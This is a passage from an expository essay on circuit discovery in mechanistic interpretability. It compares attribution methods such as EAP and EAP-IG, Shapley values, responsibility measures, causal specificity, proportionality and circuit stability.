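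The result has held up on larger models. Hanna and colleagues found the same advantage in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, though they used only 100 examples per task and did not compare the methods with direct patching. Mueller and colleagues then tested the methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their score averages how far circuits of many sizes fall from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. EAP-IG did best on average. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, EAP-IG scored 0.02, compared with 0.15 for EAP and 0.72 for randomly chosen edges.

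Direct patching scored 0.49 on the same task, although it measures exactly what the other two methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. They also point out that patching tests each edge separately, and these separate effects may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

EAP-IG remained the recommended default in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, but later methods have improved on it. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) got better results with a slower method that starts from EAP-IG's scores and learns which edges to keep. They did better still by combining several methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a method called RelP, which replaces the gradient with a differently calculated quantity.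 RelP came first on three of MIB's five tasks for Llama 3.1 and second on the other two.

### When components interact

The effects of separate components predict their joint effect only if those effects are additive. For example, two heads, each either intact or corrupted, could produce a combined output under one of three rules. Under AND, the output is 1 only if both heads are intact. Under OR, the output is 1 if at least one head is intact. Under the sum rule, each intact head adds 1 to the output.

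| Rule | Output with 2, 1 and 0 heads intact | Cost of removing one head | Gain from restoring one head | Shapley value of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who only removes heads from the intact model would conclude that the OR pair does nothing, although removing both heads would destroy the output. The two kidneys in Craver and colleagues' example are an OR pair. A researcher who only restores heads in a corrupted model would miss the AND pair instead. (The last column averages the cost of removing a head and the gain from restoring it.)

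Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out what this implies for circuit-finding methods, most of which rely on removal. They built a one-layer model with two heads that each contribute 1. To make an OR gate, they capped the sum at 1, the same function as in the flat-gradient example. With both heads intact, the uncapped sum is 2, where the gradient is zero, so EAP finds neither head. A method that removes edges one at a time, and leaves out those that make little difference, drops whichever head it tries first. It keeps the other head, which has then become essential.

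EAP-IG behaves differently in this model because blending the prompts weakens both heads together. As their sum falls from 2 to 0, the gradient is 0 for half of that range and 1 for the other half, so with enough points each head scores 1/2. Each head also scores 1/2 in the AND gate. Neither score matches the effect of removing one head, which is 0 for OR and 1 for AND. This may help explain why EAP-IG can find more faithful circuits without estimating the separate effects more accurately.

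Chen and colleagues propose adding the removal and restoration effects, and they also use the two effects to classify edges. An edge that matters only for removal belongs to an AND gate, an edge that matters only for restoration belongs to an OR gate, and an edge that matters for both belongs to what they call an ADDER. They applied this to GPT-2 small on three tasks, using a search that removes edges one at a time, a method that learns which edges to keep, and EAP.

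To check the labels, the researchers removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing a second ADDER edge added considerably more damage. The result for single OR edges partly follows from how the researchers had labelled them, so the comparisons between one edge and two are better evidence.

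Chen and colleagues also compared combined circuits with removal-only circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit from the model impaired the task more, especially with EAP, which suggests that it included backups that the other circuits missed. Combined circuits also varied less from run to run. On indirect object identification with 1,000 edges, the learning method's removal-only circuits differed from one another by about 90 more edges than its combined circuits did. With EAP, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful, but overall faithfulness was about the same for both kinds. They acknowledge that this similarity makes it hard to show that their circuits are superior.

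Their OR edges mostly came from heads that earlier research had credited with the same function, while their AND edges came from heads with different functions. For example, one type of head needed input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that attend to the previous word. This fits the idea that OR edges are backups and AND edges carry different information that a component must combine.

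The labels still depend on a cutoff. If the removal circuit is much larger than the restoration circuit, it includes weak ADDER edges that the restoration circuit lacks, and the method mislabels them as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges. The proportions also depend on how the circuits are found. The one-at-a-time search yielded nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, whereas EAP yielded far fewer OR edges.

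### Sharing credit among components

For two components, the average of the removal and restoration effects is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a larger group, imagine restoring the components one by one in a random order and recording how much each adds when its turn comes. A component's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders:

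$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ components, $S$ is the set already restored, and $v(S)$ is the output with only $S$ intact minus the output with nothing intact. The values always add up to the total effect, whereas shares of a mediated effect may not add up to it. Components that make the same difference as each other in every combination get equal values, and a component that never makes a difference gets zero.

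GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test, so a researcher has to estimate the values from a sample of random orders. Each order takes 144 patched runs per prompt. Most of these runs also put the model in a state that no real sentence would produce, with some heads responding to one sentence and the rest to another.

Shapley values also don't distinguish AND from OR. With two heads, each gets 1/2 in both cases, even though removing one head eliminates the behaviour only under AND. If 20 heads could each produce the behaviour alone, each would get 1/20, so a cutoff of 0.1 would remove them all and eliminate the behaviour.

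In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern start instead from whether an event occurs at all. They define a factor's degree of responsibility for the event as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event depends on that factor. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. Unlike the Shapley value, this measure distinguishes the two gates, giving each head a responsibility of 1 under AND and 1/2 under OR.

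In the earlier example, ten large heads contribute 0.3 each, 134 small heads contribute 0.003 each, and the MLPs favour "Tom" by 3.2, so "Anna" leads by 0.202. Removing any large head reverses the answer, so each large head has a responsibility of 1. A small head becomes decisive only after 67 other small heads are removed, so its responsibility is 1/68. If the MLPs favour "Tom" by 3.4, the lead is 0.002 and every head has a responsibility of 1. The Shapley values for the logit difference are 0.3 and 0.003 in both cases.

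Responsibility also depends on how finely one models the process. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, but Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If the model includes only who threw, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2, because Billy would have broken the bottle anyway. If it also includes whose rock hit, her responsibility is 1 and Billy's is 0, because one can hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. A backup head that becomes active only when the main head fails is like Billy. Ablating the main head alone may change nothing, but ablating it while freezing the backup in its inactive state reveals the main head's full effect.

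When behaviour varies between prompts, Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can be used to average over them. It is the expected degree of responsibility over all the situations an agent considers possible. If ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who, each has a degree of blame of 1/10 for the prisoner's death. With prompts in place of situations, a head that is decisive on one prompt in ten and irrelevant on the rest would score 0.1.

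Responsibility is hard to compute in general. Even deciding whether a factor is a cause under their definition is NP-complete when every variable has two values, so no known method is fast in every case. Responsibility also applies only to an event that either happens or does not, such as the model answering "Anna", so applying it to a logit difference requires choosing a threshold.

A claim such as "this head contributes 0.3" is therefore incomplete without a baseline, a metric and the state of the other components. A complete claim would be "replacing the head's activation with its activation on the swapped sentence, while the rest of the model runs normally, lowers the average logit difference by 0.3." Another researcher can check that claim, and it can be true even if the head's measured effect is zero with a different baseline, or more than 0.3 when its backups are frozen.

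## Causal specificity as a measure of relevance

Suppose ablating an early MLP lowers the logit difference between "Anna" and "Tom" from 3 to 0, and also stops the model from closing brackets, naming capital cities or writing grammatical sentences. Ablating one head in a later layer lowers the difference only from 3 to 2, but affects no other task. The MLP ranks higher by effect size, but someone looking for the mechanism that selects the name might reasonably care more about the head.

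Philosophers of biology face a similar problem with genes. To build a protein, a cell first copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA). The copying requires both the DNA and an enzyme called RNA polymerase, so removing either one would equally stop the cell from making mRNA. But changing the DNA sequence changes the mRNA sequence, whereas changing the enzyme mostly affects whether the cell makes any mRNA. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* points out that protein production may have thousands of causes, many of which can take only a few values.

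*Causal selection in context* (2025) credits the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters with proposing, in 2007, that causes like DNA stand out because they are specific. A maximally specific cause has several states, and each produces its own distinct effect, or close to it. If specificity is a general property of causal relationships, it could give researchers a scientific reason to single out some causes, even though their choice also reflects their interests. James Woodward, another philosopher of science, later distinguished two meanings of the word:

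- Fine-grained control: many different states of the cause lead to many different states of the effect.
- Selectivity: the cause has few other effects.

A cause can have fine-grained control without being selective, and vice versa. An attention head that passes on the name of a city might determine which country, language or currency the model mentions. This gives it fine-grained control but little selectivity, because it affects several tasks. A head that only turns one behaviour on or off is selective, but its control is coarse.

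### Influence

The idea of fine-grained control comes from David Lewis's *Causation as Influence* (2000). Lewis had long analysed causes by what would have happened without them, an approach that has trouble when a backup would have produced the same effect. In one of his examples, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who always obey the higher-ranking officer. The soldiers advance because of the major's order, but they would still have advanced if either officer had been silent.

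One solution is to count as a cause anything that changes when or how the effect happens, but this admits almost everything that precedes the effect. A distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of a thrown rock, and so how the rock breaks a bottle. Lewis thought that people may ignore such differences, just as they call a box empty when it contains a little dust. He also saw that this reply is not enough, because a real cause sometimes makes only a tiny difference too. He wrote that real causes are separated from spurious ones by "a big difference of degree", which people describe as all-or-nothing. The same could be said of transformer heads with large and small effects.

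In his new account, causation depends on many versions of the cause, not only on its presence or absence. Under the definition quoted in Goh (2020), one event influences another if the first has a substantial range of fairly similar alternatives, at least some of which would have led to different versions of the second. An event is a cause if it influences the effect directly or through a chain of such steps. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated. A different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing, so only the major has influence.

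In a neural network, ablating a component corresponds to silencing an officer, and patching it corresponds to changing the officer's order. Even if a backup hides the effect of ablating a head, patching in the head's activation from the swapped sentence might still change the answer to "Tom", as long as later layers depend on the head's output whenever the head is active.

### Fine-grained control in bits

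Lewis's definition says when there is influence but not how much. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed to measure the amount with information theory. Their measure is the mutual information between interventions on the cause, $C$, and the resulting effect, $E$:

$$I(E;\hat{C}) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C}), \qquad H(E) = -\sum_{e} p(e) \log_2 p(e)$$

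$H(E)$ is the entropy of the effect, or how uncertain one is about it before knowing how the experimenter has set the cause. $H(E \mid \hat{C})$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the setting. The hat on $C$ means that the experimenter sets its value instead of observing it. If the values were only observed, two heads that read from the same earlier component could have high mutual information even if neither affected the other.

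To apply the measure to a language model, a researcher could give it the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and patch one component at the position of "Paris". The replacement activations come from four equally likely versions of the sentence, about Paris, Rome, Madrid and Berlin. The table shows the country that the model names after each patch, for three invented components:

| Component | Paris | Rome | Madrid | Berlin | Mutual information |
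|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | France | Italy | Spain | Germany | 2 bits |
| B | France | France | France | Germany | 0.81 bits |
| C | France | France | France | France | 0 bits |

If the model always gives its highest-scoring answer, nothing remains uncertain once one knows the patch, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of the answers. For component A, each answer has a probability of 1/4, which gives $-4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = 2$. For component B, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4:

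$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81$$

Component C always leads to the same answer, so there is no uncertainty to remove.

A switch with two states can score at most 1 bit, however complicated the process it starts. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, uses such measures to examine how biologists talk about development. The presence of a single protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part, but biologists say the protein merely permits the growth, whereas an instructive cause would shape the result. A component that turns question-answering on without affecting the answer would be permissive.

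Simoes (2024) describes earlier work in which Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, inspired by Griffiths and colleagues, defined "causal entropy" and "causal information gain" for interpretable machine learning. They also studied how these measures relate to the total causal effect.

### Standing conditions and the range of interventions

Fine-grained control can exclude standing conditions that have very large ablation effects. Suppose a component writes the same pattern on every prompt, with a strength that varies between 9 and 11, and later layers work normally as long as the strength is above 5. If a researcher sets the strength to zero, the model stops preferring "Anna". But the answer is the same at strengths of 9, 10 and 11, so within its normal range the component has 0 bits of control over the answer.

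The result changes if the researcher includes zero among the settings:

| Settings and their probabilities | Control over the answer |
|---|---|
| 9, 10 and 11, equally likely | 0 bits |
| 0 with probability 1/100, otherwise 9 to 11 | 0.08 bits |
| 0, 9, 10 and 11, equally likely | 0.81 bits |
| 0 with probability 1/2, otherwise 9 to 11 | 1 bit |

The network is the same in every row. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and show that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

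Philosophers disagree about which distribution to use. According to *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, Griffiths and colleagues count only variation that actually occurs, while the philosopher Marcel Weber counts variation that is biologically normal, and the two choices give different estimates for the same causes. Philosophers therefore cannot use these estimates to settle which cause matters most until they agree on which variation is relevant. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* argues for counting only relevant biological possibilities and ignoring states that are only physically or logically possible. It argues that DNA and mRNA are then the most specific causes of a protein's sequence.

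In a network, the actual distribution could be a component's activations on the prompts in a study, weighted by how often they occur. The normal range could be its activations on ordinary text. The possible states would include every vector a researcher could insert, most of which the component never produces. Using actual frequencies can understate the relevance of components that matter only rarely. If a head changes the answer on one prompt in a hundred, it gets 0.08 bits, like the standing condition in the second row, although it might be the only thing that determines the answer on that prompt.

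The objection that the number depends on a prior choice seems correct, but it also applies to effect sizes, which depend on the replacement value. An ablation needs one replacement value, while mutual information needs a range of values and a weight for each.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, report a case where the range of interventions was unsuitable. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. To measure each number's effect, the researchers varied it from −3 to 3 and recorded how much the rebuilt image changed. One of their six designs, VQ-VAE, uses entries from a fixed codebook instead of continuous numbers, and its measured effects were close to zero. They attribute this to the method, since a decoder limited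 to a fixed set of codes may not respond to small continuous changes.

### Small effects and joint control

Mutual information does not solve the problem of small contributors, because it depends on how many outcomes a cause can produce and not on how far apart they are. Suppose four settings of one head give logit differences of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and four settings of another give 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. Each head produces four distinct results, so both score 2 bits.

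Grouping the logit differences into intervals of width 1 gives the two heads different scores. The first still scores 2 bits, but the second scores 0 because all its results fall between 3 and 4. With intervals of width 0.01, both score 2 bits again. The interval width therefore acts as a cutoff on effect size, and a researcher has to choose it before calculating any information. Recording only the chosen name instead gives the first head 1 bit, since two of its results favour "Anna" and two favour "Tom".

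A component's control can also depend on what other components are doing. Suppose the model answers "Anna" when two heads are in the same state and "Tom" when they are in different states, and each head is in each of its two states half the time. If a researcher sets one head while the other varies freely, both answers remain equally likely, so the head has 0 bits of control. It has 1 bit if the researcher freezes the other head, and the two heads set together also have 1 bit. Ranking components by their individual scores would discard both heads, although together they determine the answer completely.

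### Selectivity

Craver gives the example of a word-stem completion task, in which a person sees the first few letters of a word, such as "cha", and completes it, perhaps as "chair". Stopping the person's heart would prevent them from completing word stems, but the heart is not part of the mechanism by which people do so. If the task is demanding enough to raise the heart rate, the heart passes both directions of the mutual manipulability test.

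The heart lacks fine-grained control, because changing its rate within the normal range does not determine whether the person says "chair" or "chart". It also lacks selectivity, since stopping it ends every other activity too. Testing a component for selectivity therefore requires control tasks, which are tasks other than the one under study. (Researchers who train probes use the same terms differently: there, a control task has arbitrary labels, and a probe is selective if it does much better on the real ones.)

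In the following invented example, the target task is choosing "Anna" over "Tom". Each effect is a percentage of the total effect on that task, so that the tasks are comparable:

| Component | Names (target) | Repeating a list | Verb agreement | Closing brackets | Target minus average control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name head | 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38 |
| Copying head | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 26.7 |
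| Faint head | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Early MLP | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The early MLP has the largest effect on the target but the lowest selectivity score. But the ranking depends on which control tasks the researcher includes. Without list repetition, the copying head would have scored 40 and come first.

Roy and colleagues have published a formula for a related property, which they call intervention specificity. They change one of an autoencoder's compressed numbers, *i*, and record the squared change in every pixel of the rebuilt image. Dividing by the total turns these changes into a distribution, $p_i$, and the score is

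$$S(i) = \frac{1}{H(p_i) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A change concentrated in a few pixels has low entropy and therefore a high score. The formula measures how localised the change is within one image, but one could adapt it to language models by replacing pixels with tasks. Using the squared percentages from the table and ignoring $\varepsilon$, the early MLP would score 0.5, the copying head 1 and the name head about 13.

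The faint head would rank first, with a score limited only by $\varepsilon$, because all of its tiny effect falls on one task. A head that affected only the closing of brackets would score equally high, since the formula does not specify a target task. The score therefore helps little in choosing a circuit's members unless a researcher also considers the size of the effect on the target task. Roy and colleagues likewise measure the strength of an effect separately.

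Their results suggest that strength and specialisation can conflict. Across 90 training runs on five datasets, models with stronger effects tended to have lower disentanglement than others trained on the same dataset. Disentanglement is the degree to which each compressed number corresponds to one property of the image, such as shape or colour. They argue that using training penalties to limit how much information the compressed numbers carry suppresses some of the numbers and makes the rest more specialised, but reduces the total effect. Because the comparison is between models, it does not show that the most influential components within a language model are the least selective.

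### General-purpose components

Low selectivity is weak evidence that a component is outside a mechanism. When a touch on the head makes the roundworm back up, the signal reaches motor neurons that also move the worm on other occasions. An explanation that excluded these neurons for being unselective would have no step between the worm's sensory neurons and its muscles. Craver and colleagues also allow the same component to appear repeatedly at different stages of one mechanism. The heart is the central part of the mechanism for circulating blood, even though it is not part of the mechanism for completing words.

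The motor neurons and the heart are both unselective, but they differ in fine-grained control. Changing which motor neurons fire changes how the worm moves, whereas changing the heart rate does not change which word a person says. The same comparison could help decide whether the early MLP is part of the mechanism. If the MLP passes on which name occurred twice, patching its activation from the swapped sentence will move the answer towards "Tom", and the MLP belongs to the mechanism even though other tasks use it. If it supplies a constant that every later layer needs, the patch will change nothing. The selectivity score is 0 in both cases, so fine-grained control seems the better guide here.

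A low score can also result from a crude intervention. John Locke observed that pounding an almond changes both its colour and its taste, so pounding is a poor way to learn what the colour alone does. Setting a whole head to zero may be similarly crude. If the head carries a repeated name on some prompts and the position of an open bracket on others, zeroing it impairs both tasks, while patching in an activation that differs only in the name may leave the bracket task intact. In that case, the head's activity of carrying the name is selective even though the head as a whole is not, and constitutive relevance concerns what a part does in producing a particular behaviour.

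Another way to study reuse is to find a circuit for each of two tasks and count the components they share. If each circuit has 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and they share 12, then 60% of each circuit also belongs to the other. But this percentage depends on the cutoff, which determines how large the circuits are. Two circuits of 100 heads each would have to share at least 56, however differently the model used its heads for the two tasks. Reuse figures are therefore hard to compare unless the circuits are of similar size.

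Roy and colleagues use a measure called circuit modularity, which doesn't require choosing which neurons belong to a circuit. They change one property of the input image at a time and record how much each neuron's activation changes. The modularity score is 1 minus the average correlation between the patterns of change for different properties. They interpret a high score as a sign that different properties activate largely separate sets of neurons. But the patterns can be uncorrelated even when every neuron responds to both properties. For example, if changing an object's colour alters the activations of four neurons by 2, 1, 2 and 1, and changing its shape alters them by 2, 2, 1 and 1, the correlation is 0 and the modularity is 1, although all four neurons respond to both properties.

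Counting shared edges gives more detail than counting shared heads. A copying head might receive a name from one earlier head when the model completes the sentence about Anna and Tom, and a list item from a different earlier head when the model repeats a list. The two circuits then share the copying head but not the edges into it, so one component can belong to two distinct mechanisms.

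## Proportionality and stability as measures of relevance

If an attention head copies names in one task and list items in another, the whole head may be the wrong unit to score. A researcher could instead score the head at one position in the prompt, one direction in its output, or the individual neurons that read from it. Philosophers discuss such choices in terms of proportionality. A description of a cause is proportional to the effect if it includes all the details that make a difference to the effect, and no more.

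### Scarlet, red and the exact shade

The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. It pecked because the thing was scarlet, but "because it was red" seems a better explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too.

Woodward turned this into a principle for his interventionist theory, on which an explanation identifies changes that would have altered the outcome. *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard 2020) reports the principle as requiring an explanation to give (a) accurate information about when the effect would have been different and (b) only such information. "Scarlet rather than any other colour" fails (a), because it implies that the pigeon would have ignored crimson. Naming the exact shade from a long list satisfies (a) but fails (b), because most of the distinctions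 on the list make no difference to the pecking.

Mutual information, the measure of fine-grained control, can express both faults. Suppose the pigeon sees one of eight equally likely shades, four of them red:

| Description of the cause | Detail in the description (bits) | Control over pecking (bits) | Unused detail (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet or not | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Red or not | 1 | 1 | 0 |
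| Exact shade | 3 | 1 | 2 |

*Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) applies information measures to causes at higher and lower levels.

Woodward later dropped (b) in response to an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which an effect equals 6 whenever its cause equals 3 or 22. It would be odd to insist that "because the cause was 3 or 22" explains the 6 better than "because it was 3". Without (b), the exact shade is as good an explanation as "red". Blanchard is not convinced that the example justifies dropping (b). In a neural network, dropping it would make a complete record of a head's activation no worse an explanation than a description of the one signal that mattered.

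### When a head is too coarse and a neuron too fine

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, distinguishes two ways explanations of the same event can differ. One person might blame a car crash on the wet road and another on the driver's anger. These causes can vary independently, so she calls the difference horizontal. But "the car was going at 50 mph" and "the car was going faster than 30 mph" describe the car's speed in different levels of detail, and she calls this difference vertical. Proportionality applies to vertical comparisons, so it can help a researcher choose between an attention head and a direction within that head, but not between two heads.

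Suppose a head writes two signals into the residual stream at the last position. The name signal is +1 if the answer is "Anna" and −1 if it is "Tom", and the bracket signal is 1 if a bracket is open and 0 otherwise. Ten neurons in the next MLP read the name signal. Each adds 0.3 to the logit difference when the signal is +1 and subtracts 0.3 when it is −1, so the logit difference is either 3 or −3. One could explain the answer "Anna" in four ways:

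- *The head was working rather than zeroed.* This is too coarse. Without the head the model has no preference, but a working head is compatible with either name.
- *The head had this exact activation.* This determines the answer, but it includes the state of the bracket, which is irrelevant.
- *One of the neurons was positive rather than negative.* This is too fine. Reversing one neuron lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2.4, and the answer is still "Anna".
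- *The name signal was +1 rather than −1.* Reversing the signal reverses the answer, and the description contains nothing else.

Whether the neuron counts as relevant depends on the phenomenon being explained. If the phenomenon is that the logit difference is exactly 3, each neuron makes a difference of 0.6, so an explanation that mentions all ten has no surplus detail.

Limiting a head to one position can also remove surplus detail. If the head is active at "office" as well, but no later component uses what it writes there, then patching it at the last position alone has the same effect as patching it everywhere.

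*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* provides evidence that real heads and neurons have these opposite faults. On six tasks and five models, the researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by keeping the top 10% of units. They defined a task's circuit as the units that appeared in the circuits of at least half its prompts. With whole heads and MLPs as the units, scored by EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With single MLP neurons as the units, this difference rose to 29.4 points, but the overlap between a prompt's circuit and the task's circuit fell to 3.9%.

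Learned features, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons. The low overlap for neurons could arise even if the model computes the answer the same way on each prompt. In the invented example, ten neurons carry one signal, and a strict cutoff might select different ones on different prompts even though the signal is the same.

### The variables objection

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality can't identify the right level of description, because the result depends on which variables one allows. Her argument has three steps:

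1. Woodward's principle, as written, does not favour "red" over "scarlet". A defender of "scarlet" can choose a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at one and not the other, so the explanation satisfies both (a) and (b).
2. One could add that the variable's values must cover every possibility. But suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it or offers it food. "It was shown red, tickled or fed" then covers more possibilities than "it was shown red", so the stronger principle prefers it, although it is a worse explanation.
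3. Balancing this coverage against stability doesn't restore the preference for "red".

She traces the problem to the interventionist view that anything with at least two values can be a variable, and concludes that the theory needs stricter rules about variables.

Blanchard replies that Franklin-Hall misconstrues the demand for coverage. He also argues that the broad explanation fails to identify changes that would have altered the outcome, which is what interventionists want from explanations. Someone who learns that the pigeon was shown red, tickled or fed does not know which of these to change. "Red" is specific enough to identify the factor and general enough to show how the pecking depends on it.

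Both halves of the objection apply to circuits. Patching with a single pair of prompts is like comparing scarlet with cyan, because it tests only two values of the head's activation. If neither prompt contains an open bracket, a researcher cannot discover that part of the activation concerns brackets without also testing prompts that do contain one.

The counterpart of "red, tickled or fed" is the direction in the final sum that separates "Anna" from "Tom". Every internal state that leads to "Anna" points the same way along this direction, so citing it covers all the possibilities without unnecessary detail but hardly explains the answer. Blanchard's reply helps here, because the direction does not identify any earlier component to change. One can intervene on the direction itself, but that is almost the same as setting the answer, and interventionists require a cause to be distinct from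 its effect.

Redrawing the units also changes their scores, even though the network stays the same. In the earlier gradient example, the component's activation consisted of two numbers, which contributed −1 and −0.4 to its score of −1.4. If the researcher rotates the axes so that one points along the gradient, that direction scores −1.4 and the other scores 0. With a cutoff of 1.2 in absolute value, the circuit includes the component if it is scored as a whole, neither number if the two are scored separately, and only the direction along the gradient if the axes are rotated.

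Merging units can also hide effects. If a head writes one signal that raises the logit difference by 2 and another that lowers it by 2, the head as a whole scores 0.

The choice of axes is partly constrained. The gradient changes from prompt to prompt, so axes that concentrate the score for one prompt may not do so for the next. An MLP also applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so researchers have a reason to treat neurons as units. There is no comparable reason to prefer one set of axes in the residual stream, so researchers who score a direction there need to justify choosing it separately.

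### Stability

A causal relation is more stable when it holds under a wider range of background conditions. In two experiments, Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo found that people preferred stable causal relationships even when the overall strength was the same. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that philosophers have used the word "stability" for two separate virtues.

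Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz (2017), in the *Proceedings of the 15th Congress of Logic, Methodology and Philosophy of Science*, treat specificity, proportionality and stability within one information-theoretic framework. They show that the interventionist test for causation is formally equivalent to testing whether specificity, or fine-grained control, is above zero. If so, a yes-or-no test of relevance has a cutoff of zero bits, so nearly every component in a dense network passes it.

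They also distinguish stability from the range of invariance. The range of invariance concerns the values of the cause, for example how far one can scale up a head's output before the logit difference stops responding, while stability concerns how other variables affect the relationship.

A background variable can influence an effect without influencing the relationship between that effect and its cause. Suppose patching a head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, and a researcher then adds another sentence to the prompt. If the two values become 4 and 2, the sentence has raised the logit difference by 1, but patching the head still lowers it by 2. If they become 4 and 3.5, patching lowers it by only 0.5. Only the second result counts against the stability of the relationship between the head and the logit difference. Measuring the intact model alone would not distinguish the two results,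 since its logit difference is 4 in both.

### Does the same circuit come back?

One can also ask whether a circuit's membership is stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that is made from a sample of prompts and should come with a measure of uncertainty. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, verb agreement and a task in which the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt. For each, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They then repeated the circuit search on each dataset with EAP-IG.

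The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, at which two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. The average was 0.790 for new datasets from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Surprisingly, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, but the averages are not fully comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

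Some of the variation comes from the model rather than the method. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small, a typical edge's effect varied between prompts by about half its average. The EAP estimates varied more, often by more than their average.

Changing the settings could matter more than changing the prompts. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges. Another version, which used a different replacement value and combined scores differently, found a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. On indirect object identification the overlap was 0.071, but this is weaker evidence because each circuit's answer differed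 from the model's on more than two thirds of the prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a similar sensitivity to method. Circuits of heads and MLPs that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

These figures may exaggerate the instability of the underlying mechanism. With a cutoff, a slight change in an edge's score can add it to the circuit or remove it, and *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that small differences between paraphrases can considerably alter which edges a search selects. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index treats every edge as equally important, so it could miss a stable core with a changing periphery. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*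 (2025) avoids all-or-nothing membership by using "soft circuits", a continuous version of the usual subsets.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Between two samples of examples, the circuits' edges overlapped by 0.77 and 0.58 for the two behaviours studied, but the vectors were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The researchers expected this because each vector is an average over many features and depends little on any single edge. This is evidence that one can recover a useful direction even when many edges differ between samples, though it comes from only two samples and one model.

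Better scoring can reduce the variation from resampling. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out that EAP-IG gives every gradient along the path between the prompts equal weight, even if the activation changes much more on some parts of the path. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and from 1 to 4 in the second, and that the metric equals the activation up to 1 and then stays at 1. The metric changes by 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total rise of 4 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 2. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the activation's change on that part of the path, which gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1. In tests on four models, circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least about as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG.

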